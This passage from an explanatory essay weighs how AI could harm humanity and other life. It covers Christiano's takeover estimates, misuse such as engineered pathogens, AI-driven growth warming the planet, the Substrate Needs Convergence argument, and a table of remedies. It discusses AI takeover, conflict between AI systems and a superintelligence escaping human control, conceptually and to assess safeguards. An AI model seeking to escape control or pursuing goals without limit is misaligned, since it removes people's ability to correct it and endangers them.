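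Even so, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was conflict. If powerful AI systems fought each other, a few days' advantage could decide who won, so the effort of sparing people would no longer be trivial. He also considered pollution and warming from rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger than machines that enclose the Sun.

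These estimates are about people. A system that cared slightly about people might preserve only the parts of the biosphere they need, or it might move people into an enclosed habitat and use the rest of the planet.

### Harm to life without goals in the AI

A person can supply the goal, for example by getting a predictor to help design a weapon. Torres mentions engineered pathogens far deadlier than COVID-19. These could kill a great many people, but a pathogen made to infect humans would leave most other species unharmed, and few people want to end all life. Misuse is therefore a greater threat to humanity than to the biosphere as a whole, unless it leads to something like a large nuclear war.

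Economic growth could do broader damage without anyone intending it. Suppose ten thousand companies each ask a predictor how to expand, and each follows the advice. No company wants to warm the planet and no AI has a goal, but the companies' combined energy use could follow the path in the table. People changed the climate with fossil fuels in the same way. AI would speed up growth by removing the shortage of skilled workers that now limits it, which might leave lawmakers less time to respond.

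The most ambitious argument of this kind, the theory of *Substrate Needs Convergence*, holds that any population of machines able to sustain itself fully without people would gradually change under evolutionary pressure to expand, until Earth was uninhabitable for biological life. Its supporters think this is unavoidable in principle, whatever goals the designers give the machines.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts its argument with the usual one, in which a system deliberately pursues instrumental goals. In the new argument, parts that happen to cause more parts like themselves become more common, whether or not anything intends this. Suppose one type of factory leaves the air slightly drier, and dry air slows rust. The factories that dry the air most will last longest, and if machines copy whatever lasts, the air will keep getting drier.

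According to the same essay, no built-in control system can detect and correct most of the effects that machines have on their surroundings. Some of these effects help the same machines survive or multiply. Since machines need different conditions from living things, the changes eventually go beyond what people can survive.

Selection requires variation, and machines will vary for reasons other than copying errors. Machines that learn will change after they are built, and different companies will build different machines. Critics have objected that machines would vary too little for selection, because they can copy information much more accurately than organisms copy genes. Copying errors could indeed be very rare. If machines made a trillion copies of their instructions a year and error correction missed one mistake in 10²⁰ copies, a mistake would get through about once in 100 million years.

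Another objection is that machines could expand into the rest of the solar system, or restrain themselves. Supporters reply that nearly every machine would have to restrain itself, since any group that didn't would outgrow the others. That reply holds only if the others can't stop such a group. Governments and immune systems suppress many things that would otherwise spread, and machines might do the same. Drift towards conditions hostile to life seems possible in a machine economy that nobody controls, but the claim that no design could prevent it needs much stronger support.

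This route requires no goals in any single system, but it depends on machines that can mine, manufacture, and repair and copy themselves without people. A predictor that people run in a data centre doesn't meet that condition.

### Remedies for each route

| Source of harm | Remedies |
|---|---|
| An AI pursues a goal without limit | Predictors without goals, goals that end with the task, reliable shutdown, or not building such systems |
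| People misuse a capable system | Limits on who can use it, checks on requests, secure storage of the model, defences against weapons |
| AI speeds up economic growth | Legal limits on total heat, pollution and land use, agreed between countries |
| Self-sufficient machines evolve | Keeping machines dependent on people for power, parts and copying, or not building general AI |

A goal-free predictor addresses the first route but could make the third worse, since companies might use a safe and capable adviser more freely than a dangerous one. The guardrail Bengio proposes would probably not prevent this, because no single answer about a power station noticeably changes the chance of dangerous warming. The guardrail would protect other species only if its designers counted harm to them as harm.

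A cap on total heat would work whether or not any AI had goals, as long as somebody could enforce it. A cap set at 1% of absorbed sunlight would still allow about 61 times present energy use. But a cap would not restrain a superintelligence that had escaped human control, so it can't replace the remedies for the first route.

Torres considers two policies that would address several routes at once. Governments could strictly regulate projects that aim at general AI, or they could stop the research altogether. Torres leans towards stopping it, but notes that hardly anyone has studied how to prevent a technology from being developed. Each developer can follow Häggström's rule without waiting for governments, but this achieves little if the others carry on.
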